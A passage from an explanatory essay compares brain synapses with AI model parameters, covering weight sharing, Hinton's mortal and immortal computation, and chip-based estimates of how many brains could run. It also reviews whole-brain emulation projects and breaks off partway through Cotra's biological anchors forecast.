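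Dividing 190 trillion synapses by these averages gives between 44 trillion and 183 trillion distinct connections. Even the lowest figure is 44 times the number of parameters in K2.6.

The extra synapses may add little storage. Suppose each of the 53 synapses has 26 evenly spaced strengths, which is what 4.7 bits allows. Storing the strengths separately would take about 250 bits. But if the receiving neuron just adds them, the sum has only 1,326 possible values and takes a little over 10 bits, so one 16-bit weight could replace all 53 synapses. This wouldn't be true if the synapses sat on different branches that process their inputs separately.

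The repeats don't look accidental. The researchers simulated axons that formed as many synapses as the real ones but placed them at random on the dendrites within reach, and strong connections were much rarer than in the tissue. Several synapses might make a connection more reliable, since each one often fails to release neurotransmitter.

### One filter for 3,025 places

The brain also repeats whole circuits. To see an edge anywhere in view, a visual system needs an edge detector at every point. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, need to store each detector only once. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is a well-known example. Its first layer covers a picture with a grid of 55 × 55 positions and has 96 units at each, every one looking for a different feature. Each unit receives a patch of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 inputs:

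55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 units

290,400 × 363 = 105,415,200 connections

96 × 363 = 34,848 weights, without the biases

Each weight is used in 3,025 connections, one for each position on the grid. If every unit had its own weights, the layer would need 105 million weights.

A synapse can't be shared in this way, because it is a physical junction between two particular cells. A human retina has about a million ganglion cells. Meister counts about 40 types, so each type appears about 25,000 times on average. A synapse count includes every copy. A brain that built AlexNet's first layer would use 105 million synapses, while the network stores the layer in 34,848 numbers.

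Weight sharing reduces a network's storage but not its arithmetic. For each picture, AlexNet's first layer does one multiply-accumulate for each of its 105 million connections. The version built from synapses would handle one signal at each of the same connections. The number of synapses therefore matches the number of operations in one run of a network more closely than the number of parameters. In a fully connected layer, the numbers of operations and parameters are the same.

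Nobody knows how much of the brain's synapse count comes from repeated circuits. If vision takes up 30% of the cortex, it uses about 50 trillion synapses. If the average visual circuit were repeated 100 times, only about half a trillion of those would be distinct, which is half the number of parameters in K2.6.

Repeating similar neurons across the visual field lets each copy adapt to its own part of the scene. Retinal cells, for example, cover much smaller patches near the centre of gaze than at the edges. But each copy has to learn separately or rely on the design the genes provide. One training picture gives each AlexNet filter 3,025 patches to learn from, whereas a neuron learns only from its own patch.

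Language models apply the same weights to every word, much as convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in an image. According to Kimi, K3 activates 104 billion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. Applying those weights to a million tokens takes about 10¹⁷ multiply-accumulates, 550 times the number of synapses in a brain. Similarly, people use the same language areas for one word after another when they read.

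### One set of weights, thousands of conversations

A synapse stores its weight and uses it in the same place, and on Carlsmith's estimate a spike arrives there only once every one to ten seconds. A chip's weights are much busier. K3's 1.4 terabytes would fit in the memory of 18 H100s. At peak speed, these chips do about 8.9 × 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates a second, which means they use the average weight 3,200 times a second. (Individual weights vary a lot. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 896 specialised groups of units, of which 16 are active for each token.)

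The 18 chips therefore store 1/68 as many connections as a brain but process 50 to 500 times as many per second. At that speed they could produce about 86,000 tokens a second, enough for nearly 13,000 conversations at the pace of human speech. Real systems manage fewer because each conversation needs its own memory and the chips spend some time waiting for data.

All these conversations use the same weights, and an engineer can load the same file onto any number of other machines. A 100-gigabit-per-second network link would copy K3 in about two minutes. Nobody can copy the synapses of a living person, so a second expert has to study for as long as the first.

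### Mortal and immortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton calls a digital model immortal because exactly the same model can run on different machines. If one machine fails, the model's knowledge is still stored in a file. A mortal computation depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware, so what it has learned is lost when that hardware fails. Brains are mortal in this sense because a synaptic weight is useful only in the network where it developed.

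*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) offers a more precise test. A computation is immortal if it's defined by reference to a specification that a whole class of machines satisfies, and mortal otherwise. For ordinary software, that specification is the instruction set, a list of operations that programs can use and that differently built processors carry out with the same results.

Hinton argues that immortality requires high energy use and precise manufacturing, because every machine must behave identically. Hardware without that requirement could use very low-power analogue circuits and learn to exploit their irregularities. *Mortal Computation* (2023) predicts large savings in both energy and hardware cost. It proposes that the connection weights themselves should serve as the memory, as they do at a synapse, so that the machine stores and computes in the same material.

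The energy penalty may be smaller than this suggests. At their rated speeds, the newest chips process about as many connections per watt as a brain does. They need large batches to get near those speeds, and they can fill them because thousands of users want the same model. Copying therefore offsets some of the extra energy it requires.

Mortal hardware also makes learning harder. Backpropagation, the backward pass that gradient descent relies on, needs an accurate model of the network's calculations, which analogue hardware doesn't provide. Hinton says that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for such hardware. A new analogue machine also has to acquire what an old one had learned by imitating its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

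Identical digital copies can share much more than people can. Thousands of copies can each train on different data, compute changes to their weights, and then all adopt the average of those changes. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they do this. A person who speaks 200 words a minute, at a generous 10 bits a word, would need about 950 years to say that much.

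The distinction between mortal and immortal computation is less sharp than the words imply. An engineer who could read an analogue chip's internal signals might train a second chip to match it layer by layer, or work out its weights one group at a time. Either method might be much faster than training the second chip to imitate the first one's final answers. Engineers could also train a model digitally, load it onto many analogue chips and let each chip make small corrections for its own irregularities. A brain is so mortal partly because nobody can read its signals or set its synapses in such detail.

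### More knowledge from fewer connections

Trillion-parameter models store far more facts than any person knows and match experts at many tasks, although they have hundreds of times fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. K2.6 writes software in several programming languages and, according to NVIDIA, can direct up to 300 subordinate agents through 4,000 coordinated steps. Hinton says that two earlier models, GPT-4 and Gemini, could learn thousands of times more than any one person. Such ability in a smaller system would be hard to explain if size measured ability in the same way for models and brains, so one possible conclusion is that a parameter contributes as much to ability as many synapses do.

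Another explanation is that the models have had far more training. Kimi K2 read 15.5 trillion tokens, about 15 for every parameter. A person hears and reads at most a billion words by adulthood, or about two billion tokens, and so has nearly 100,000 synapses for every token. K2 used each weight almost 500 billion times on average during training. At one spike a second, a synapse would be used about 800 million times in 25 years. A small network with a lot of practice may learn as much as a large one with little. If so, a parameter isn't inherently better than a synapse. A direct test would be to train a network with 190 trillion weights on one person's experience, which nobody has done.

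Models may also have a better learning rule. Backpropagation adjusts every weight according to its effect on the error, and it isn't clear that brains can do anything as exact. *Parameter vs Synapse?* notes that some people think the brain has something better than backpropagation, while others think it has a clumsy approximation. It adds that artificial networks of spiking units perform much worse than standard ones, which may mean that a parameter is worth more than a synapse.

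People, however, learn to talk and reason from thousands of times fewer words than K2 was trained on, though they also learn from what they see and touch, and evolution gives them a head start. These findings are compatible if the brain's learning rule is good at learning from little experience but poor at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections. The brain's enormous number of synapses might be what lets it learn from so little.

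The last explanation is that most of the brain does things other than language. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which are closely involved in language, make up about 6% of the cortex, or roughly 10 trillion synapses. That is only ten times the number of parameters in K2.6 and less than four times the number in K3. But this count leaves out the knowledge people use when they talk, much of which lies elsewhere in the cortex, and it includes synapses that do work the models don't, such as helping to control speech.

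The ratio is very different for hearing. The auditory cortex takes up about 7% of the cortex and has about 11 trillion synapses, whereas OpenAI's Whisper, which has fewer than two billion parameters, transcribes speech nearly as well as people do. The auditory cortex also recognises voices, locates sounds and follows music, so Whisper performs only some of its functions. Still, the ratio is several thousand for hearing and about ten for language, which suggests that no fixed number of synapses corresponds to one parameter.

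Of these explanations, the difference in training has the clearest numerical support, and the difference in tasks certainly accounts for some of the gap. The evidence doesn't show how much a better learning rule adds, but it does show that a model can do a great deal of expert work with fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. This matters for forecasts that estimate the required size of a model from the brain.

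### How many brains the world's chips could run

Several writers have converted the world's AI chips into an equivalent number of human brains. Derek Shiller of the research group Rethink Priorities does this in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*. He starts from Nvidia's announced sales of 3.5 million of its latest chips, assumes these were about 60% of world output, and estimates a total of roughly 5 million chips a year, with a combined peak of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2025. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that is equivalent to 13 million brains.

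*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) starts from electricity instead. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. Sharma subtracts a share for cooling and other overheads, then assumes that 5 to 30% of the rest went to machine learning and that the chips delivered 10¹² FLOPs per joule, well below their rated efficiency. This gives 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s, equivalent to between 180,000 and 1.1 million brains at his central figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain. He puts the full range at 10⁵ to 10⁷ brains, but his highest figure for a brain, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would lower the bottom of that range to about 18,000.

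At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, Sharma's chips would come to 1.8 to 11 million brains, not far from Shiller's 13 million, although the two methods have little in common. The result depends much more on the figure chosen for the brain than on the estimate of the chips. Shiller suggests that the part of the brain needed for a mind might take only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, because much of the brain runs the body and people born with one hemisphere can live normally. Another unit he uses is a language model with 7 billion parameters that processes 100 tokens a second, which needs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. K3 needs the same amount to produce text at the pace of speech.

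These figures assume that chip speed is the limit. The number of brains is far lower if each distinct brain has to keep its own synaptic weights in memory. One byte for each of 190 trillion synapses takes 190 terabytes. Five million chips with 192 gigabytes each would have 960,000 terabytes in total, enough for about 5,000 brains.

| What one brain or model is assumed to need | Number that Shiller's 2025 chips could run |
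|---|---|
| 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (a seven-layer network for every neuron) | 6 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (Sharma's central figure) | 1.3 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central figure) | 13 million |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (only the part needed for a mind) | 130 million |
| 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s (a small language model) | 9.3 billion |
| 190 terabytes of memory | 5,000 |
| 1,000 terabytes of memory (Sharma's figure) | 1,000 |

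Sharma's memory figure is probably too high. He describes a synapse as having roughly 4.7 distinguishable states, but the measurement was 4.7 bits, or about 26 states. Even 1,000 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each would need only 590 terabytes.

Shiller forecasts the number of digital minds, which he defines as AI systems with enough traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and flexible intelligence. He leaves open whether they are conscious. In his middle scenario, AI chips provide 6 × 10²³ FLOP/s in 2030. If between 0.001% and 10% of that ran digital minds, and each needed as much computing power as a human brain, 6,000 to 62 million digital minds could run at once.

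He also estimates demand, by guessing how many people and companies would want AI friends, assistants, workers and so on. His median estimate is about 5 million digital minds in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050. He concludes that a shortage of chips is unlikely to limit their number. Most of these systems would be idle for much of the day, so a single set of chips could serve many.

Shiller is cautious about FLOP/s as a unit, since chips differ in precision and memory and brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. Some of his inputs also contain mistakes. His rule of two FLOPs per parameter for each token implies that a model with 405 billion parameters needs 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to process 100 tokens a second, but he gives 8 × 10¹⁴. He estimates 10¹² FLOP/s for a mouse brain by dividing the human figure by 1,000, because a mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons, but his table lists 7 × 10¹³.

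Memory would be a much smaller obstacle if the brains were copies of one another. Suppose engineers ran a working model of one person's brain on clusters of 10,000 chips, each cluster with 1,920 terabytes of memory. Each cluster would need to store the 190 terabytes of synaptic weights only once. If each neuron's current state took two 16-bit numbers, as in Izhikevich's model, every copy would add about a third of a terabyte. A cluster could then hold 5,000 copies, and the world's 500 clusters could hold 2.5 million, compared with only about 5,000 brains if each were different. The copies would have to stop learning, or learn only what they could all share, because each one that changed its own synapses would need another 190 terabytes.

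## Simulating a human-sized brain: what whole-brain emulation would need

Calculating how many copies of a brain the world's chips could run assumes a working model of a brain, which nobody has. Whole-brain emulation is the effort to build one. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) proposes scanning a particular brain in detail and writing software that follows the scan closely enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Later reviews still use this roadmap to measure progress. The hardware needed depends on how much of the brain the software has to track.

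### Matching the outputs or the inner workings

Sandberg and Bostrom express the difference between a simulation and an emulation in mathematical terms. Let x be the complete state of the brain at one moment. One rule, f, turns that state and the incoming signals I into the next state, and another rule, g, turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A model simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its rule for getting from one state to the next is also the same as the brain's, though it may record the state in a different form. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, told the Allen Institute, a research non-profit, that language models are in a sense brain simulators.

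Requiring an emulation to match the original brain exactly would be too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference can grow until the model and the original no longer agree. But brains work despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting a model whose errors are smaller than that noise.

Whole-brain emulation would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not a theory of how brains produce thought. Similarly, software that imitates an old computer reproduces the contents of the memory and what the processor does to them, without reproducing the electronics underneath. Nobody yet knows how much of a brain's detail a model can leave out.

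Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as one with an accurate wiring diagram at the level of synapses, nearly all of the neurons, a variety of cell types, at least a point model of each neuron, and timing fine enough to follow spikes. No model of a human brain comes close to meeting the wiring requirement, since the largest sample of human brain that anyone has mapped at this resolution is about 0.00007% of the whole.

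### From groups of neurons to single molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange possible models by level of detail, and each level counts something different:

| Level of detail | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons, and the connections between groups | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network | Every neuron's firing and every synapse | 10¹⁸ |
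| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in small compartments of every neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | The same, plus the concentrations of chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | Every molecule | 10⁴³ |

Neuron and synapse counts are most useful for spiking network models. Population models can ignore individual cells, while the computation needed for more detailed models depends on the number of compartments or molecules in the brain. The most detailed models, which follow individual atoms, are not feasible for anything as large as a brain. Even on powerful computers, these simulations usually cover a few microseconds at most, whereas ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close.

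The roadmap also extrapolated hardware trends to forecast when computers would be fast enough. According to the table that AI Impacts reproduces, supercomputers would be able to emulate the brain as a spiking network in 2019, and ordinary computers costing $1 million would in 2042. For emulation that included electrophysiology, the dates were 2033 and 2068. The 2019 forecast was only a few years early, since the American supercomputer El Capitan reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024. Yet nobody has emulated a human brain at any level of detail, because speed was only one of the requirements.

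### The largest simulations so far

Three simulations have roughly as many neurons as a human brain or cerebellum, and a fourth models a mouse's cortex in much finer detail:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Share of a human brain's 190 trillion synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer (2020) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 80 | 3% |
| Digital Twin Brain, 14,012 GPUs (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 25% |
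| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | 0.01% |
| CerebroSim, LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | 53% |

The Digital Twin Brain and CerebroSim both have as many neurons as a human brain, but the Digital Twin Brain has a quarter as many synapses and CerebroSim has about half as many.

Yamaura and colleagues built their cerebellum model from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each is a single point whose voltage adds up its inputs, drains away over time, and triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold. They compared the resting model's firing rates with those in animals, then tested a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. During the reflex, the model's Purkinje cells fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range of 20 to 100 recorded in animals. On 82,944 processors, the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time, so one second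 of activity took nearly ten minutes.

The Digital Twin Brain also uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with four types of synapse. The team took its structure from three kinds of brain scan (*Digital Twin Brain*, 2023). One gave the density of neurons in each three-millimetre cube of tissue, another the chance that two cubes connect, and a third the share of connections that stay local. The individual synapses are statistical guesses.

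In the model, neurons in the cerebellum and brainstem have an average of 100 inputs each, and all others have 1,000. A real human brain has about 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum, so with those averages it would have only about 24 trillion synapses in total. The model has 47.8 trillion, so about 44 billion of its neurons must have 1,000 inputs. It therefore seems to have far too many of these larger neurons, each with too few synapses.

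The team tuned the model to match functional MRI scans, which track slow changes in blood flow and average over hundreds of thousands of neurons in each measurement. The simulated signal had a correlation of 0.75 with a volunteer's scan across the cortex, and above 0.98 in the regions that received the visual input. After further training, the model predicted people's ratings of emotional images with a correlation of 0.655. These are weak tests of the wiring, because the team had adjusted the model to fit such scans and very different patterns of spikes can give the same average.

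The simulation in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons averaged 7 spikes a second, 79 times slower at 15 and 119 times slower at 30. Roughly four times as many spikes took less than twice as long. A straight line through the lowest and highest results suggests that the simulation would still be nearly 50 times slower than real time with no spikes. The work that remains without spikes, which includes updating every neuron at every time step and keeping the GPUs synchronised, doesn't depend on signals crossing synapses. The brain's energy supply suggests that cortical neurons average about one spike a second or fewer, and at that rate this work would take nearly all the computing time. These results are the best evidence from a real machine that neuron counts can matter for computing speed.

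The mouse simulation puts its detail in the neurons. Each neuron is a tree of many compartments, and each compartment has its own voltage and ion flows, according to the Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Japan's University of Electro-Communications (2025), which built the model with the Allen Institute, reports that it covers 86 connected regions. The simulation used 145,728 processors of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, according to a researcher's blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

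The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections and ran it in a resting state. The run shows that a simulation of this size is possible, but not that the model mouse could see or move. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute called the simulation "a technical milestone", GeekWire reported. A model of the human cortex would need about 1,800 times as many neurons and 6,300 times as many synapses. Whether the computing needed grows with neurons or with synapses, running it at the same speed would take more than a thousand Fugaku supercomputers.

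The newest of the four is CerebroSim, which Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They also derived its structure from MRI scans. They emphasise the code's efficiency, which fell by only 6 to 9% when they spread it across more of the machine. They present the simulation as a tool for studying brain disorders, a use that would require testing it against real brains.

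Older projects show how hard such tests are to do well. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, eventually modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex down to the ion channels. It had no map of the real connections, so its researchers placed synapses where branches came close together and then removed enough to match the known density. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting connections are realistic only in a statistical sense. Many different settings can also produce the same overall activity, so a match doesn't show that the settings are right. The Allen Institute tuned a model of the mouse visual cortex to reproduce the firing of real neurons, but a later study found that the model's electrical currents were wrong. The researchers had to adjust the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas to correct them.

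### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

Suppose a brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and each one takes 4 bytes of memory, while each neuron takes 100 bytes for its voltage and other variables:

Synapses: 2 × 10¹⁴ × 4 bytes = 800 terabytes

Neurons: 86 billion × 100 bytes = 8.6 terabytes

Storing the synapses takes 93 times as much memory as storing the neurons. At 80 gigabytes per chip, the synapses would fill the memory of 10,000 H100s, and the neurons would fill that of 108.

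Four bytes per synapse is already tight, because a computer has to store where each synapse leads as well as how strong it is. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes. If the simulation sorts synapses by the chip that holds the receiving neuron, the address only has to identify one of that chip's 8.6 million neurons, which takes 24 bits. That leaves one byte for the strength and none for the time a spike takes to arrive.

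Limited memory probably explains why the Digital Twin Brain has so few synapses. Its 14,012 GPUs had 16 gigabytes each, or 224 terabytes in all, enough for 4.7 bytes per synapse in the model. The full 190 trillion synapses would have had little more than one byte each.

Feng and colleagues avoid storing most of this by recalculating a neuron's synapses whenever it fires. A program that generates random-looking numbers gives the same ones every time it starts from the same seed, so it can recreate the same connections each time. Izhikevich's earlier simulation did something similar. The method suits a model with made-up wiring, but it wouldn't work for an emulation of a particular person, because no short formula would recreate the synapses that the person's experience has shaped. The computer would have to store them.

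*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website for the 2025 report, gives estimates for the mouse and the human:

| | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | about 7,000 | One modern GPU is enough | One modern GPU is enough |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | One modern GPU is enough | One modern GPU is enough |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 220 billion | 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ | 1 to 2 terabytes |
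| Human | 86 billion | about 190 trillion | about 10¹⁹ | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes |

The human memory estimate works out to 5 to 16 bytes per synapse, and the mouse estimate to 5 to 9. At a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, the human FLOP/s figure allows about five operations per synapse per step. The underlying models range from simple point neurons to neurons with five compartments, and none includes the lasting changes in synapses that form new memories.

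The full report also gives a figure for the mouse of only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 50 to 100 times lower than the website's. The gap is probably due to different ways of handling synapses, because Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating them only when a spike arrives reduces the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude. At the lower figure, a single top-end GPU could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain, but holding the model in memory would take at least four, since each has at most 288 gigabytes.

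Memory has fallen further behind arithmetic speed over time. Zanichelli and colleagues find that between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan in 2024, arithmetic speed rose about 42,400-fold but memory capacity only 540-fold. Across the industry, arithmetic speed has grown 3-fold every two years, the rate at which chips read their memory 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

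Network links matter because a neuron's targets are spread over many chips. If 86 billion neurons fire once a second and each spike has to reach 2,200 synapses, all on different machines, with a five-byte message to each, the network carries about 950 terabytes a second. That is 51 gigabytes a second for each of the 18,432 LineShine nodes that CerebroSim used. A node's links can carry 200 gigabytes a second, but only with packets of several kilobytes. The average message in CerebroSim was 357 bytes. Sent separately, messages of that size would use only about 4.4% of the capacity, or 9 gigabytes a second, well short of the 51 needed.

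Feng and colleagues deal with this by bundling messages going the same way and passing them from node to node. They also take advantage of the time real spikes take to travel. The average delay in their model is 76 time steps, so the computer can send a spike early and deliver it at the right moment while doing other calculations.

Even so, CerebroSim ran at 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used. The mouse simulation reached an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a machine capable of more than 4 × 10¹⁷. Peak FLOP/s, which most comparisons with the brain use, is therefore a poor guide to how well a computer can simulate a network of this kind.

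Some chips store synapses next to the arithmetic circuits and compute only when spikes arrive. The largest such system, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is about 1/75 as many neurons as a human brain has, but only about 1/1,500 as many synapses.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, shows that computing power may not be the main obstacle to emulating a brain. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of tracing cells by hand on microscope images. Its 302 neurons have about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 electrical junctions. At 4 bytes per connection, the diagram would fit in about 30 kilobytes. Yet no model reproduces everything the worm does, which includes finding food, avoiding harm, sleeping, mating and learning from experience.

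OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, links a model of the worm's neurons to a simulated body that can crawl. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm can't respond to what it touches or smells. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the neurons. It models 136 of the neurons in many compartments with 14 types of ion channel, and its simulated worm zigzags towards food. Its designers set the strengths of the synapses by searching for values that reproduced activity recorded in real worms, rather than reading them from the wiring diagram.

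The diagram's main gap is that it shows which neurons connect but not what each connection does. Researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's cells and have to guess the rest. The diagram also omits chemical signals that spread between cells without using synapses. One group stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, measured the response across 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring. Also, as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, even though mostly the same neurons touch each other.

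Another approach trains an artificial network on recordings of neural activity instead of modelling the biology. A 2024 model trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict about 20 seconds of activity. The paper estimated that predicting 180 time steps, instead of about 20, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### What the fly's wiring diagram made possible

The adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and researchers finished its wiring diagram in 2024. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a working model with few assumptions. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter to determine whether its signals excite or inhibit. The only number they had to set was the effect of a single synapse. They chose it so that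 activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made a particular feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

With that number fixed, the model correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. Some of the tests involved silencing a neuron in the model and then in a live fly. The model also suggested that one type of taste neuron suppresses feeding, which was previously unknown. These results are good evidence that synapse counts capture much of what a connection does, at least in a fly.

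The model is far from a working fly. Its neurons are silent until the researchers activate them, and it has no body. It leaves out electrical junctions and most slow chemical signals, and its synapses never change, so it can't learn. Other groups have built a simulated fly that walks, grooms and follows scents, but it runs on relatively simple controllers instead of a model of the whole brain. A separate model of 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system matched known properties of the real cells only after researchers trained it to detect motion. When they changed which connections excite and which inhibit, it stopped working well.

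### Paying by the neuron and computing by the synapse

Researchers usually quote the cost of a wiring diagram per neuron. The worm's cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100. Researchers use this unit because people have to check the shape of each cell. Software traces neurons through the microscope images and finds the synapses by itself, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together. One such mistake can assign thousands of synapses to the wrong cell, so correcting neurons also corrects most of the synapses.

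At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. This is a rough estimate, because the labour depends on how far a neuron's fibres extend. Checking a neuron took 19 minutes in the fly project, but checking just the local part of one mouse pyramidal cell's axon takes about 40 hours. Granule cells, which make up most of a human brain's neurons, should be much quicker to check. Better software is also reducing the labour, and one recent system sped up checking 84-fold on high-quality images.

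The work of imaging a brain depends on its volume. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of data, about an eighth to a sixth of the world's digital storage in 2025 by one estimate. Once software has extracted the connections, the synapses take up 800 terabytes, about three million times less. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

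Counting progress in neurons can also mislead, because mapping every granule cell in the cerebellum would cover 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 0.2% of its synapses.

### When emulation might arrive, and whether it would matter beside AI

In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expect full emulations of a young zebrafish and a fruit fly in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. They recommend mapping the wiring and measuring the activity and chemistry of the same individual small animals, to learn how to predict what a neuron does from what it looks like. Emulating larger brains will depend on such predictions, because nobody foresees a way to record every neuron in a living mouse, let alone a person.

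Forecasts of a few decades could be too long or too short. AI may shorten the wait, since it is quickly getting better at checking neurons. Researchers would still need to slice and photograph a brain, and to find out by experiment which chemical details matter. The worm example is a reason not to assume that a wiring diagram is enough for an emulation.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that being able to copy emulated brains might have an immense effect on the economy, and that individuals might want backups of themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues mention using emulations to test treatments for brain diseases, and the hope that AI built on the human brain's architecture would be easier to align with human values.

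The economic case for emulation has weakened since 2008, because language models already do much of the work that copied brains were expected to do. One emulation with 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of synapses would fill the memory of 12,500 to 37,500 H100s. The language model Kimi K3 fits on 18, which can serve thousands of people at once. If many copies of one emulated person shared the same stored synapses, the cost of each copy would depend on arithmetic rather than memory. Each copy would need the full speed of 10,000 H100s at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or of one H100 at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. Even the lower figure is hundreds of times what K3 uses to produce text at the pace of speech.

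Emulation would still offer a particular person's memories and way of thinking, or a faithful copy of a diseased brain on which to test drugs, neither of which a language model can provide. Both uses need much more accuracy than general cognitive work does. An emulation with the right wiring but slightly wrong chemistry might think fluently and still not be the person whose brain it copied, much as drugs or lack of sleep can change someone's judgement and mood without affecting their vocabulary. Such errors could also weaken the safety argument, which is that an emulation could be trusted because it would share a real person's values.

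## The biological anchors forecast: from brain capacity to a date for advanced AI

Researchers have long turned estimates of the brain's computing power into dates for human-level AI. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level machines in 2010, based on when computers would match the brain's operations per second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, used the same method around 2000 and expected such machines in the late 2020s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

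A computer as fast as a brain is of little use until someone trains it, so Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, and then when somebody could afford it. She called a model transformative if copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she took to mean making the economy grow about ten times as fast. She started each estimate from a quantity in biology, which she called an anchor, such as the computation a brain does in its first 32 years.

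### From a brain figure to a training budget

Cotra put most weight on estimates that treat the future model as a neural network like those of 2020, but about as powerful as a brain. Three quantities determine the computation needed to train it:

Training FLOPs = F × H × N

F is the number of FLOPs the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. A language model takes in three or four words per subjective second. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. N is the number of these stretches that training requires. It grows with the number of parameters, P, and her central estimate was N = 1,700 × P^0.8.

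The synapse count affects the forecast through F. Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain comes from counting spikes through synapses. Cotra expected the networks of 2020 to be less efficient than brains, so she multiplied this figure by ten to get 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

She then estimated P from F. Each parameter in a typical network takes part in 1 to 100 FLOPs per run, and she expected a transformative model to run 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second, partly because a synapse receives a spike about 0.1 to 2 times a second. She settled on about 30 FLOPs per second for each parameter, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Cotra described this as slightly fewer than the brain's synapses, but it is about 60% more than the 190 trillion synapses estimated from direct counts. It is also about 100 times the number of parameters in Kimi K3.

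Cotra was least certain about H, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Learning to write grammatical English needs only a short horizon, because a few words are enough to show a mistake. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and learning to do that might need a very long horizon. Cotra thought evolution had produced this ability in animals by selecting among them once a generation, so a model might need months or years of experience before anyone could tell whether it had become a better learner.

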